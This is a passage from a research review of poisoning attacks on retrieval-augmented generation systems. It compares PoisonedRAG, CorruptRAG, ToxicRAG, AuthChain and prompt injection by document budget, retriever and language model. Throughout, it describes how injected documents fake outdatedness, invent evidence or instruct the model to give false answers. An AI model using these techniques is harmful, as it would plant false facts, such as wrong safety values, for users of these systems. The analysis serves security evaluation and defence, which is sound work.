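*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, a master's thesis (He, 2026), reports the test that best separates displacement from the other two effects. LightRAG is an open-source system that retrieves passages of text and builds a graph of the people, objects and rules mentioned in them. Its corpus in this experiment was the UK's official guidance on building regulations, split into 850 passages. The attacker wanted LightRAG to give a wrong value for a specific provision, such as a minimum escape stair width below the true one.

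In the experiment, He attacked 150 questions in two separate halves of 75 and asked each question three times. The attack was the black-box form of PoisonedRAG, with 1, 3 or 5 documents injected per target (N). The budgets were nested, so each larger set of documents included the smaller ones, and a lucky set at one budget does not affect the results. Before running any attacks, He registered the prediction that success would rise with N.

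An answer counted as a success only if it contained the attacker's value, omitted every required correct value and was not a refusal. This is stricter than PoisonedRAG's substring matching.

| N | Success, first half | Success, second half | Correct value missing from the answer | Target's own injected documents, as a share of references cited | Other references cited per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
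| 1 | 16.0% | 10.7% | 34–40% | 22–23% | 3.3–3.6 |
| 3 | 17.3% | 15.1% | 46–49% | 31–34% | 5.9–6.7 |
| 5 | 21.8% | 26.7% | 60–62% | 42% | 6.8–7.0 |

The success rate rose with the number of injected documents in both halves, although in the first half the increase from one document to three was only three answers out of 225. The evidence for the overall trend is stronger, since none of 50,000 random reshufflings of the results within each question produced a trend as strong.

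Better retrieval cannot explain the rise in success rate, because every answer to a targeted question already cited the injected document at N = 1. At the larger budgets, the answers cited about 99% of the injected documents.

Displacement is also an unlikely explanation. The system put 20 passages in the context, so by the formula above, five injected documents would not push out any correct passage in the top 15. He makes the same argument from the number of clean references per answer, which grew from about 3.5 to 7 as N rose. This suggests that the injected documents were added to the correct evidence rather than replacing it.

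The argument from the references is weaker than it looks, because the thesis counts a reference as injected only if it was written for the target in question, and so treats documents injected for other targets as clean. Each attack covered 75 targets at once. At N = 5, the corpus therefore held 375 injected documents beside 850 clean passages, so about 31% of it was injected if each document forms one passage. In PoisonedRAG's tests, the injected share was about 0.002%, and documents written for one target reached the context for only 0.3% of other questions in the black-box setting. Building regulations cover related matters, so documents written for one provision could easily appear in answers about another. The clean index was also built from just two volumes, so if LightRAG cites whole documents, at most two references per answer could have been clean, and much of the growth would have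 come from documents injected for other targets.

This would raise the effective budget above N and the injected share of references above 42%, but displacement would still not occur. Even if the context included five documents from other targets as well as the target's own five, it would still contain any correct passage in the top ten.

Across both halves, a single injected document succeeded 13.3% of the time. If each document were an independent attempt, three would have succeeded 35% of the time and five 51%. The measured rates were 16.2% and 24.2%, so the documents did not act as independent attempts in this system, although the same assumption fitted PoisonedRAG's results on Natural Questions well.

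The remaining explanation is the injected documents' share of the evidence, which roughly doubled while success rose by a factor of 1.8. This reasonably supports the idea that additional documents outweigh correct ones, but the support comes from eliminating the alternatives. Strongly correlated attempts would also produce a slow rise. If no document works on most questions and a well-worded one works on a few, five documents would do slightly better than one for reasons unrelated to their weight in the context. A direct test would compare five near-copies of one document with five written separately, because near-copies add weight to the false answer without giving the attacker new attempts.

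LightRAG's graph turns each indexed document into descriptions of entities and relations, which the model reads alongside the passages. In a later batch of experiments, He found that injected wording also reached the model through these descriptions. An additional document may therefore add more than one piece of evidence to the context. The attack still worked with the graph switched off, so the passages alone were enough.

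The scoring was stricter and the context four times as large as in the PoisonedRAG tests, so the low success rates are not evidence that LightRAG is safer than the systems tested there. At N = 5, about 61% of answers lacked the correct value, but only 24% counted as successes. The difference includes refusals and answers with some other wrong value. A wrong value is harmful to someone checking the width of an escape stair, whether or not the attacker chose it. Going from one document to five raised the share of answers without the correct value by 24 percentage points and the success rate by 11.

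### RAG Security Bench: adding correct documents instead

The experiments so far varied the attacks. In their benchmark, RAG Security Bench, Zhang and colleagues instead kept the attacks the same and added correct documents. The benchmark covers 13 attacks and 7 defences on five question-answering datasets. To make results comparable, it uses a common set of 100 targets for each type of attack on each dataset, one default retriever and one default language model, GPT-4o-mini. The system retrieves five texts, and the researchers ran each test five times and averaged the results.

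They also built two expanded versions of each of the five datasets. For each target question, GPT-4o-mini wrote five additional texts supporting the correct answer for the medium version and 30 for the large version. Each text begins with the target question to make it rank highly. On Natural Questions, this adds 500 or 3,000 texts to a corpus of nearly 2.7 million, an increase of at most about 0.1%.

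The table shows two attacks on Natural Questions. CorruptRAG-AK is the variant of CorruptRAG in which a language model rewrites each document to read like ordinary reference text. The F1 scores imply a budget of five documents for both attacks. Because N equals k, multiplying the F1 score by five gives the average number of injected documents that reached the context.

| Correct texts added per target | PoisonedRAG, black-box: injected documents in the context | PoisonedRAG, black-box: success | CorruptRAG-AK: injected documents in the context | CorruptRAG-AK: success |
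|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8 | 62% | 4.8 | 88% |
| 5 | 2.4 | 11% | 2.0 | 50% |
| 30 | 1.0 | 3% | 0.9 | 20% |

PoisonedRAG's 62% success rate is well below the 97% that Zou and colleagues reported, although the retriever found its documents just as often. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to the choice of language models for writing the documents and answering the questions.

The same pattern appeared on the other four datasets. PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 65–91% to 20–35% with five added texts, and to 4–11% with 30. CorruptRAG-AK held up better everywhere, but its success rate still fell by at least half in the large versions.

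Five injected documents are evidently much less effective when the corpus also contains five correct answers to the same question. Part of the loss comes from retrieval. The added correct texts begin with the question, as black-box PoisonedRAG's documents do, so the retriever is unlikely to rank one set consistently above the other. If the ranking were random, an average of 2.5 injected documents would reach the context with five correct texts in the corpus, and 0.7 with 30. The measured values for PoisonedRAG are 2.4 and 1.0, so its documents get roughly their proportional share of the places in the context.

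Most of the loss comes from the clean texts that fill the remaining places. In Zou and colleagues' controlled test on Natural Questions, two injected documents among five succeeded on 76% of targets and three on 84%. In the medium expansion of the dataset, an average of 2.4 succeeded on 11%. The language models differ, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable, but the difference in models took PoisonedRAG from 97% to 62%, which makes it unlikely to explain a fall from around 80% to 11%. The content of the clean texts is a better explanation. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini check the texts retrieved without an attack, and for most questions in the original Natural Questions, only one text supported the correct answer. Two injected documents therefore usually outnumbered the correct texts in the original dataset, but typically competed with two or three in the expanded one.

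The same random-order calculation shows how many documents an attacker would have to inject to compensate. With N injected documents, C added correct texts and five places in the context, the expected number of correct texts in the context is 5C / (N + C). To bring this below one, the attacker needs more than 20 documents per target in the medium version and more than 120 in the large one. N = 5 is therefore large for a question that the corpus barely covers and very small for one that it covers well. Two papers that both inject five documents per target can still be testing attackers of very different strength if their corpora differ in how well they cover the questions.

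This also helps explain why results on retrieval depth vary. On the original Natural Questions, Zhang and colleagues found that most attacks stayed effective regardless of the number of retrieved texts, because a deeper search added mostly irrelevant material. On the expanded versions, a deeper search retrieved more of the injected documents but also more correct texts, so most attacks did not become more successful. The two CorruptRAG variants were exceptions on the medium version of Natural Questions, becoming more effective as the context grew.

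The expansions are more artificial than the texts on an ordinary well-covered topic. An operator cannot write 30 extra texts for the attacker's targets without knowing what they are. Correct documents on the web also rarely begin with the exact question a user will ask, so they would compete less well with PoisonedRAG's documents for places in the context. The fall in success rate is therefore probably close to an upper limit for this many correct texts. The success rate should still fall for ordinary well-covered topics, because a corpus that discusses a question often will tend to return several texts that agree on the answer.

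### How far the language model matters

None of the budget curves above was measured on a frontier model of 2026, and most of the measurements come from older or smaller language models. The main PoisonedRAG results used PaLM 2, which Google no longer offers. MIRAGE's test of retrieval depth and the default tests in RAG Security Bench used GPT-4o mini. The thesis by He, the most recent of these studies, used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model from September 2026 that is much weaker than the strongest available.

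The choice of model could change these results considerably. Zhang and colleagues also tested the unchanged attacks on ten models using Natural Questions. All were vulnerable, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released by Anthropic in 2025, resisted markedly better than the rest, especially when the attacker wanted a specific false answer. Displacement depends on ranking, so it would be the same for any model that reads the same context, but models can differ in how much weight they give to five documents that agree. A model that judged documents by their source or plausibility could have a much flatter budget curve, and one that relied heavily on agreement could have a steeper one.

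## What equal budgets do to comparisons between attacks

PoisonedRAG's published success rates were measured with five injected documents per target. The later attacks CorruptRAG (2025), AuthChain (2025) and ToxicRAG (September 2026) each use only one. An attack's native budget is the number of documents per target used in its original paper.

All three later attacks are designed to make one document outweigh the clean texts retrieved with it. CorruptRAG's document presents the correct answer as outdated. Its AS version is a filled-in template, and its AK version is that text rewritten as ordinary prose. AuthChain supports the false answer with a chain of invented evidence and an appeal to authority. ToxicRAG describes invented events that changed the answer, then names several institutions that supposedly accept the new one.

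The table gives each attack's success rate on Natural Questions at its native budget. The AuthChain figure comes from tests by Lu and colleagues, and the others come from the attacks' own papers.

| Attack | Native budget (N) | k | Model answering | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 5 | 5 | PaLM 2 | 97% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 1 | 5 | GPT-4o-mini | 97% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 1 | 5 | GPT-4o-mini | 95% |
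| ToxicRAG | 1 | 5 | Llama-3-8B | 88% |
| AuthChain | 1 | 5 | Llama-3-8B | 83% |

With five documents injected per target, the black-box version of PoisonedRAG succeeded on 88% to 99% of targets across eight language models and three datasets, so its high success rate does not depend on one choice of model.

PoisonedRAG ties for first and ToxicRAG comes fourth when the attacks are ranked by the last column. But when Lu and colleagues gave every attack one document and the same language models, ToxicRAG came first on Natural Questions and PoisonedRAG came last. The table cannot show how much of this reversal is due to the budget, because the language model also differs between rows.

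### One language model, two budgets

GPT-3.5 is the only language model used in both the PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG tests. In the CorruptRAG paper, Zhang and colleagues kept PoisonedRAG's three datasets, its default retriever (Contriever, an open model), its similarity measure and its retrieval depth of 5. They attacked 100 questions per dataset and allowed every attack one document per target. In the table below, the five-document column comes from the PoisonedRAG paper and the rest from the CorruptRAG paper.

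| Dataset | PoisonedRAG, N = 5 | PoisonedRAG, N = 1 | CorruptRAG-AS, N = 1 | CorruptRAG-AK, N = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 92% | 54% | 90% | 94% |
| HotpotQA | 98% | 60% | 92% | 94% |
| MS-MARCO | 89% | 55% | 87% | 86% |

Black-box PoisonedRAG's success rate was 34 to 38 percentage points lower with one document than with five. For the white-box version, the difference ranged from 24 to 45 points. The single document reached the context for at least 97% of targets, so poor retrieval does not explain the lower rates, but the document shared that context with four clean texts.

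At their native budgets, the two attacks look about equal. One CorruptRAG document scored between 2 points higher and 6 points lower than five PoisonedRAG documents. When each attack injected one document, CorruptRAG led by 31 to 40 points. The native-budget scores alone understate CorruptRAG's improvement because they don't reflect that it reached nearly the same success rate with a fifth of the documents.

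The native comparison is still informative here because the attack with the smaller budget did about as well. An attacker allowed five documents can inject just one, so CorruptRAG's best result at N = 5 cannot be worse than its result at N = 1. With five documents, CorruptRAG should therefore at least roughly match PoisonedRAG on this system. If CorruptRAG's single document had scored much lower than PoisonedRAG's five, the comparison would not have shown which attack was better, because the extra documents could have explained the gap.

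### When five documents score lower than one

In the same kind of comparison with GPT-4o-mini, black-box PoisonedRAG strangely succeeded less often with more documents. It succeeded on 69% of Natural Questions targets with one document in the CorruptRAG tests, but on 62% in RAG Security Bench, whose F1 scores are possible only with five documents per target. The table compares the five attacks that appear in both evaluations, with GPT-4o-mini answering and k = 5.

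| Attack | Natural Questions, N = 1 | N = 5 | HotpotQA, N = 1 | N = 5 | MS-MARCO, N = 1 | N = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 69% | 62% | 83% | 81% | 69% | 81% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 67% | 64% | 66% | 79% | 59% | 78% |
| Prompt injection | 85% | 94% | 95% | 99% | 87% | 90% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 97% | 89% | 98% | 100% | 92% | 76% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 95% | 88% | 97% | 99% | 96% | 96% |

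The prompt injection attack here plants a document that instructs the model to give the false answer, instead of presenting that answer as a fact.

With four more documents, PoisonedRAG scores seven points lower on Natural Questions and CorruptRAG-AS sixteen points lower on MS-MARCO. Extra documents should not weaken an attack this way, so other settings must differ enough to hide the effect of the budget. The benchmark ranks texts by cosine similarity, while the CorruptRAG tests use the dot product. Each evaluation also drew its own sample of 100 questions per dataset, and the benchmark excluded questions that the clean system already answered with the false answer, which probably removed a few successes that the attack would not have caused.

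The model that writes the documents can matter more than any of these. The benchmark used GPT-4o-mini to draft PoisonedRAG's false claims, and many of the drafts still failed the attack's own check after the maximum number of attempts. Zhang and colleagues then tried stronger models for writing the documents in the benchmark's Natural Questions test, while still using GPT-4o-mini to answer the questions. Success rose by up to 22 points at the same budget, reaching 73% with documents by GPT-4.1-mini, 79% with GPT-4 and 84% with GPT-4.1. They kept GPT-4o-mini as the default partly because of the price, which they estimated at $10 for this attack on one dataset, compared with $390 for GPT-4.

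One of these extra runs comes close to repeating PoisonedRAG's original test, with GPT-4 both writing the documents and answering the questions. The black-box attack succeeded on 80% of targets and the white-box attack on 63%, compared with 97% and 99% in the original. Neither the budget nor the choice of models explains these gaps of 17 and 36 points. Cosine similarity is an unlikely cause, because PoisonedRAG still succeeded on at least 97% of Natural Questions targets in its own test with that measure. Judging may account for some of the difference, since PoisonedRAG's manual check of GPT-4's answers gave 92% and 93%. Other possible causes include the choice of questions, the prompt and the exact version of GPT-4.

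This weakens the GPT-3.5 comparison too. If two evaluations can differ by 36 points at the same budget, a 38-point gap between budgets could come largely from other settings. The PoisonedRAG paper has better evidence for the effect of the budget, from a controlled test in which raising the number of injected documents in the context from one to five added 46 to 55 points. A budget difference could therefore explain the whole drop with GPT-3.5, and probably explains most of it given how much the two set-ups share, but it cannot explain why the attack did worse in the benchmark.

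### Which orderings depend on the budget

Comparing the attacks within each evaluation avoids many of these problems, because every attack faces the same retriever, language model and judge. With GPT-4o-mini, CorruptRAG-AK led black-box PoisonedRAG by 26 points on Natural Questions, 14 on HotpotQA and 27 on MS-MARCO when each attack injected one document per target. With five documents each, it led by 26, 18 and 15 points, so CorruptRAG's one-document rule doesn't fully explain the lead. The lead might shrink if both attacks used a stronger model to write their documents, since 84% with documents by GPT-4.1 would put PoisonedRAG only 4 points behind CorruptRAG-AK's 88% on Natural Questions. However, only PoisonedRAG has the stronger model in that comparison, and CorruptRAG-AK might also improve with it.

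The order of CorruptRAG-AS and prompt injection does change. On Natural Questions, CorruptRAG-AS led by 12 points when each attack injected one document and trailed by 5 when each injected five. On MS-MARCO, its 5-point lead became a 14-point deficit. Part of the reason on Natural Questions may be that prompt injection's single document was not retrieved for 10% of targets, and injecting more documents can raise the chance that at least one is retrieved. Assuming the attack never succeeded without retrieval, it succeeded on about 94% of the targets for which its document was retrieved, and its success rate in the five-document benchmark is also 94%. But CorruptRAG-AS's success rate fell between the two evaluations, which a larger budget alone should not cause, so the change in order may depend on the other settings as much as on N.

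Document budgets probably do not explain another change in order, between PoisonedRAG and prompt injection. PoisonedRAG beat prompt injection by 97% to 62% on Natural Questions in the PoisonedRAG paper, which gave both attacks five documents. In the CorruptRAG tests, with one document each, prompt injection won on all three datasets and with all four language models. But prompt injection also leads by 9 to 32 points in RAG Security Bench, where both attacks get five documents.

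The change is more likely due to the language model and the form of the baseline. The PoisonedRAG paper placed the target question inside the instruction, and the retriever returned on average only about 3.7 of the five documents on Natural Questions. The later evaluations used versions that put the question in a separate part of the document to help with retrieval, and about 4.6 of five reached the context in the benchmark. The newer models also seem more likely to follow an instruction in a retrieved document, although none of these papers tested the two changes separately.

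Some rankings of attacks hold at any budget. Corpus poisoning optimises a text for retrieval but includes nothing to lead the model to the false answer. With five documents per target, it succeeded on 1% of Natural Questions targets in the PoisonedRAG paper. With one document, it succeeded on 2% to 6% of targets in the CorruptRAG tests. Adding copies of a document that almost never leads the model to the false answer raises the success rate very little.

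### Equal budgets, different rankings

Lu and colleagues ran the broadest comparison at one document per target. They tested five attacks on three datasets with four small open models, two Llama and two Qwen. The ranges below run from the lowest to the highest success rate across the four models, all at k = 5.

| Attack, N = 1 | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 30–46% | 22–46% | 34–43% |
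| CorruptRAG-AS | 47–58% | 39–49% | 28–45% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 73–77% | 55–63% | 58–62% |
| AuthChain | 80–83% | 67–70% | 53–61% |
| ToxicRAG | 86–91% | 74–80% | 61–63% |

ToxicRAG had the highest success rate in 11 of the 12 dataset-model combinations and tied with CorruptRAG-AK in the twelfth. AuthChain was second on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, but CorruptRAG-AK beat it on MS-MARCO with three of the four models.

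In the table, PoisonedRAG's score on Natural Questions falls from its native 97% to between 30% and 46% under the one-document rule, and the attack comes last on that dataset with every model. But these rates are well below the 52% to 69% that the CorruptRAG paper reports for the same attack at the same N and k. The gap between the two sets of results is even larger for CorruptRAG-AS, which scored between 89% and 97% in its own paper but between 47% and 58% in the table.

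The ranking of these two attacks also became less consistent. In the CorruptRAG paper, CorruptRAG-AS beat black-box PoisonedRAG in all 12 combinations of dataset and model, by 15 to 37 points. In Lu and colleagues' tests, PoisonedRAG was ahead in 3 of 12. The budgets were equal in both evaluations, so something else must explain the change. Lu and colleagues used smaller language models, a different retriever and a very small corpus. They also counted an attack as successful only if the system had not given the false answer before the attack.

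CorruptRAG-AS may be especially sensitive to the answering model because it relies on one fixed wording. The AK version words the same claim differently, and the two did about equally well with the GPT models. With the small open models, AK did better in every case, by 12 to 31 points. This suggests that wording mattered more for those models, though Lu and colleagues did not test the two versions with a GPT model in the same set-up.

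Matching budgets also doesn't control for the authors' other choices. The ToxicRAG and CorruptRAG papers each rank their own attack first. This need not reflect unfairness, since researchers would be less likely to write a paper about an attack that did not beat its rivals. Researchers also tune their own attack to the test system more carefully than they tune the baselines. RAG Security Bench is a useful check on CorruptRAG because it has the same first author but still ranks CorruptRAG behind prompt injection on Natural Questions.

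ToxicRAG has had no comparable check, and its smallest leads deserve little weight. Its success rate on Natural Questions with Llama-3-8B was 88% in one experiment but 71% in another that appears to use the same settings. The lower rate would put it below AuthChain.

The PoisonedRAG, CorruptRAG and ToxicRAG papers all gave their baselines the same number of documents as their own attack, and the benchmark appears to do the same. In this group, one-document results end up beside five-document results when someone collects headline scores from several papers, as in the table at the start of this section.

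### Two attackers, one question

All the comparisons so far test each attack alone, but *PoisonArena* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) has attacks compete. (MIRAGE and the topic-level attack are not by this team, although their first authors are also named Chen.) The attackers target a contested question, such as who won a presidential debate. Each wants a different false answer, injects a limited number of documents and does not know what the others are doing. The system can usually give only one answer, so when one attacker succeeds, the others tend to fail.

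Seven attacks were first tested separately. One of them, GASLITE, had an F1 of 1.00, so its budget must have matched the retrieval depth. If the other attacks had the same budget, each attacker could fill the whole context when working alone.

Four of the seven attacks had F1 scores of at least 0.97, so nearly all of their documents were retrieved. Their success rates ranged from 49% for AdvDecoding to 87% for GASLITE. With equal budgets and almost equal retrieval, most of this 38-point spread must come from how effectively the documents influence the model's answers.

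The attacks ranked differently when two targeted the same questions at once than when each was tested alone. Black-box PoisonedRAG on its own succeeded on 74% of targets, 25 points more than AdvDecoding, but AdvDecoding consistently did better in both retrieval and the final answer when the two competed. CorpusPoison on its own had an F1 of 0.85, lower than AdvDecoding and both versions of PoisonedRAG, but its documents were retrieved more successfully than theirs in direct competition.

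The size of the budget may explain this. If two attackers each inject as many documents as the context can hold, there are twice as many injected documents as places in the context. Each attacker's documents then have to outrank the other's as well as the clean texts. An F1 near 1.00 shows that an attack's documents outrank the clean texts, but not by how much. AdvDecoding's documents may score far above the clean texts and PoisonedRAG's only slightly above them, but this difference would show only when the two attacks compete for the same places.

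If each attack injected one document and k = 5, both documents would usually fit in the context. The contest would then depend mainly on which document had more influence on the language model's answer, and PoisonedRAG might do better. Even when budgets are equal, their size helps determine whether the contest tests retrieval or influence on the answer.

To turn many such contests into a ranking, Chen and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for rating competitors from the results of their matches. Each attack i has a strength θ_i, and the probability that it beats attack j is

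P(i beats j) = e^(θ_i) / (e^(θ_i) + e^(θ_j))

Two attacks of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 1 in strength gives the stronger attack a chance of about 73%. In each round, a random group of two or more attacks targets the same question. A judge identifies the winners, and the researchers adjust the strengths to make that result more likely under the model. They stop once the ranking has stayed the same for a set number of rounds, such as 50.

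Giving each attack a single strength assumes that a stronger attack tends to beat every weaker one. This assumption fails if A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which could happen here because one attack may win on retrieval and another on persuasion. The estimated strengths also apply only to the budget used in the contests. An attack that wins by filling the context could rank much lower if each attack were limited to one document.

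### Whether to match at one document or at five

Researchers who want to match budgets still have to choose a number, and both common choices favor some attacks over others.

Injecting one document per target is the better test of how persuasive a document is, because the document usually has to succeed alongside clean texts. In the CorruptRAG paper, Zhang and colleagues object that PoisonedRAG's five documents let injected material dominate the system. When the context contains only injected documents, a researcher does learn little about how each would fare against real evidence.

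Injecting five documents per target can also bring every attack's success rate close to 100%, which makes the attacks hard to compare. On HotpotQA in the PoisonedRAG paper, prompt injection, both versions of PoisonedRAG, and the documents containing only the false claim all succeeded on 93% to 100% of targets. With GPT-4o-mini on the same dataset, the black-box version of PoisonedRAG beat the white-box version by 17 percentage points when each injected one document, although both documents were always retrieved. In the benchmark, where each injected five, the gap was 2 points. Tuning a document's wording for the retriever may make the document less convincing, and four more documents may make up for that.

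The case against N = 1 is strongest for attacks whose documents depend on one another. InceptionRAG and Micro-Collaborative Poisoning, both from September 2026, use several documents that work together. Suppose an attack spreads a false claim over three documents so that none of them states it in full. This attack has no one-document version, because putting the whole claim in one document would make it a different attack. If an evaluator injected only one of the three documents, a failure would show only that this document does not work alone.

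An attack that needs several documents to work together is weakened when any of them fails to reach the context, and a test at N = 5 can measure this effect. If each of three necessary documents has a 90% chance of reaching the context, independently of the others, all three arrive only 73% of the time. PoisonedRAG's documents can substitute for one another, so losing one does less damage. On the other hand, documents that each state only part of a claim may be harder for a moderator to recognise as false. A one-document test cannot reveal either difference.

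Matching at N = 5 requires the evaluator to choose four more documents for attacks designed to inject only one. CorruptRAG-AS fills a template with the question, the correct answer and the false answer, so its five documents for a target are identical unless the evaluator varies the wording. Identical texts have the same similarity score, so the retriever ranks them together and usually includes all or none of them in the context. Injecting five copies therefore makes retrieval little more likely than injecting one, and a filter for exact duplicates would remove four of them.

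The benchmark's results for CorruptRAG-AS are consistent with this. On Natural Questions, an average of 4.3 of its five documents reached the context, and the attack succeeded on 89% of targets. On MS-MARCO, an average of 3.4 reached the context, and the attack succeeded on 76%. If the copies were identical, an average of 3.4 would mean that all five arrived for about two-thirds of the targets and none for most of the others. CorruptRAG-AK avoids this problem if the language model writes each document separately, and it succeeded on 96% of MS-MARCO targets. The comparison at N = 5 may therefore have tested how CorruptRAG-AS was extended to five documents as much as it tested the original attack.

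A budget of five documents per target can still reveal differences between attacks if the corpus contains more evidence for the correct answers. On the original Natural Questions corpus, the success rates of prompt injection, CorruptRAG-AS and CorruptRAG-AK were within 6 points of one another. With five correct texts added per target, prompt injection fell from 94% to 16% and CorruptRAG-AS from 89% to 14%, while CorruptRAG-AK still succeeded on 50%. Retrieval explains some of the new gap, because an average of 2.0 CorruptRAG-AK documents reached the context, compared with 1.0 for prompt injection and about 0.4 for CorruptRAG-AS.

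Another response is to keep each attack's native budget. Lu and colleagues treat the one-document limit as a distinct threat model, and on this view PoisonedRAG and ToxicRAG describe different attackers. Someone who can edit five pages poses a different risk from someone who can post once, and an operator may want to know about both. A native score serves that purpose well if it comes from a system like the operator's and is reported with its budget.

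The argument does not support ranking the attacks by those scores. The threat model limits what an attacker can do, but he can use any attack within that limit, not just the one published for it. An attacker with five documents could use PoisonedRAG or write five CorruptRAG documents, and an attacker with one could use any attack that works with a single document. To find the best method for either attacker, a researcher has to compare the methods under that attacker's limit. Taking the threat models seriously therefore still requires matched budgets, with one comparison for each attacker of interest.

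Equal budgets also allow a fair comparison of cooperative attacks. An attacker who can add only one document cannot use an attack that needs three, so the N = 1 comparison should leave that attack out. It belongs in comparisons at N = 3 or more, where the other methods can also use the extra documents.

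## Why equal document counts can still be unequal attacks

In the ToxicRAG comparison, Lu and colleagues gave every attack one document per target. But on Natural Questions, the language model read more than two injected documents per question on average, because the retriever also returned documents written for other targets. The nominal budget, the N a paper states, was 1, but the effective budget, the average number of injected documents the model read, was as high as 2.35.

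At the same N, one attack's documents may also be several times as long as another's, or may take far more computation to produce.

### Documents that reach the wrong question

Lu and colleagues sampled 100 questions from each dataset. For the main tests, they indexed only the clean passages labeled as relevant to those questions. On Natural Questions, this left 115 to 127 passages out of nearly 2.7 million. They then added all 100 injected documents to the same index, so the attacker had written almost half of what the retriever could search.

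With ToxicRAG on Natural Questions, injected documents for all targets together filled 47% of the context, or 2.35 of its five places. A target's own document can fill only one place (20%), so at least 1.35 documents came from other targets. In general,

effective budget = k · (injected share of the context)

spillover ≥ effective budget − min(N, k)

where spillover is the average number of documents in the context that the attacker wrote for other targets. The ranges below cover all five attacks in the comparison.

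| Dataset | Clean passages per target | Injected share of the index | Injected share of the context | Effective budget | Spillover, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1.2 | 44–47% | 45–47% | 2.25–2.35 | 1.25–1.35 |
| HotpotQA | 2 | 33% | 37–43% | 1.85–2.15 | 0.85–1.15 |
| MS-MARCO | 91 | 1.1% | 14–19% | 0.70–0.95 | 0 |

The lower bound is uninformative for MS-MARCO, where the index held 9,139 clean passages and the average context contained less than one injected document. But Lu and colleagues also report that 66% to 88% of questions had at least one injected document in the context. Subtracting this share from the effective budget gives the average number of injected documents beyond the first, which is at most about 0.1. Spillover was therefore probably small on MS-MARCO.

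The retriever also affects spillover. Lu and colleagues ran the same ToxicRAG documents through four retrievers. On HotpotQA, the effective budget was 2.05 with the default retriever, and the attack succeeded on 70% of targets. With the other three, the effective budget was between 1.2 and 1.35, and the attack succeeded on 55% to 65% of targets. On Natural Questions, success was also highest with the two retrievers that returned the most injected documents. This hints that stray documents help the attacker, but the retrievers also differ in how they rank a target's own document, and there is no clear pattern on MS-MARCO.

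### What the stray documents displace

An injected document about another question can help the attacker mainly by displacing a clean passage from the retrieved results, and how much this helps depends on what that passage contains.

On Natural Questions, the index held about 1.2 relevant clean passages per target. If the retriever always returns these and the target's own injected document, about 2.8 places in the context remain. Filling those at random from the rest of the index would add about 1.3 stray documents, for a total of 2.3 injected documents per context, which is within the measured range of 2.25 to 2.35. The strays therefore probably displaced mostly passages about other questions, which would not have helped the model. Strays may do more damage on HotpotQA, where a question needs two passages and the second may resemble the question only loosely, so a few strays could displace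 it.

The small index probably helped the attacker more than the strays did. In a full corpus, the texts retrieved alongside the injected document are the closest matches among millions, and more than one may support the correct answer. Sampling removed nearly all such texts before the attack began. Injecting and testing one target at a time, as in the MIRAGE experiment, would eliminate the spillover but not restore those texts. The model's context would still contain one injected document, about one relevant passage and three passages on unrelated subjects.

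On full corpora, the nominal and effective budgets are nearly equal. In the CorruptRAG tests by Zhang and colleagues, injecting one document per target gave an F1 of 0.33, equivalent to one injected text among the five retrieved. The PoisonedRAG tests by Zou and colleagues had only 50 injected documents at a time in a corpus of millions, and very few of them were retrieved for questions they did not target.

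In the ToxicRAG comparison, spillover on each dataset was similar for all five attacks, so it probably does not explain how they ranked. Spillover matters more when comparing these results with another paper's results for N = 1. An evaluator can remove it by restoring the corpus after each target.

### How a small index hides weak retrieval

The sampled index can also change how the attacks rank against each other, because it makes retrieval easy for all of them. On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, every attack got at least one injected document into the context for 99% to 100% of questions. On Natural Questions, an injected document ranked first for only 47% of questions with ToxicRAG, compared with 90% with PoisonedRAG. But a document only has to rank fifth to enter the context, which is easy in such a small index.

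Retrieval was harder on MS-MARCO, which has 91 clean passages per target. ToxicRAG got at least one injected document into the context for 66% of questions there, the lowest share of any attack, compared with 88% for PoisonedRAG. Its lead over the strongest baseline was also smaller, at 0 to 4 points compared with 5 to 11 on the other two datasets. These results are consistent with the small indexes having compensated for ToxicRAG's weaker retrieval, although the datasets differ in other ways too.

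Lu and colleagues tested the effect of index size directly on HotpotQA by adding clean background documents until the index held 100,000. ToxicRAG's success varied less than that of CorruptRAG-AS. That is some evidence against the concern, but they chose the background documents at random. A random 2% of a corpus contains, on average, only one of the 50 texts that best match a given question, and leaves out the other 49 that would have been the injected document's real competitors.

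*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, by Chang, Bao and colleagues, supports the distinction between corpus size and competition. They injected one document per question into 11 full corpora, each document beginning with a short string of words optimised to raise its similarity score. Corpus size had no visible relation to success, and the documents reached the top five about as reliably among 5.4 million texts as among 36,000. Success depended on how closely the fifth-ranked clean text matched the question, since the injected document has to outrank that text to enter a five-document context. On MS-MARCO, the similarity of the fifth-ranked clean text averaged 0.75 for questions where the injected document was retrieved and 0.82 where it was not.

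A sampled index of 120 passages is therefore easy to attack mainly because it contains no clean passages that closely match the target. An evaluator who cannot index a full corpus could keep the best-matching clean texts for each target instead of a random sample. Lu and colleagues warn readers not to interpret their main results as retrieval over the complete corpora.

### Document length

Lu and colleagues also say that they matched the number of documents but did not fully equalise their length. ToxicRAG prompts its language model to write up to 220 words. PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG-AK, as described in their own papers, prompt for about 30 words and put the question before the generated text.

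The table shows what one document of each kind would contribute to a context with four clean passages, using the average passage and question lengths that Chang and colleagues report for each corpus. The middle column is included because the ToxicRAG documents that Lu and colleagues print as examples are only about 100 words long.

| Dataset | PoisonedRAG: share of the words in the context | ToxicRAG, 100 words | ToxicRAG, 220 words |
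|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 11% | 24% | 41% |
| HotpotQA | 20% | 35% | 54% |
| MS-MARCO | 14% | 31% | 50% |

By document count, every entry would be 20%. Five PoisonedRAG documents on Natural Questions contain about 196 words in total, fewer than ToxicRAG can use in a single document. Under a budget measured in words, PoisonedRAG at N = 5 and ToxicRAG at N = 1 would be roughly equal attacks.

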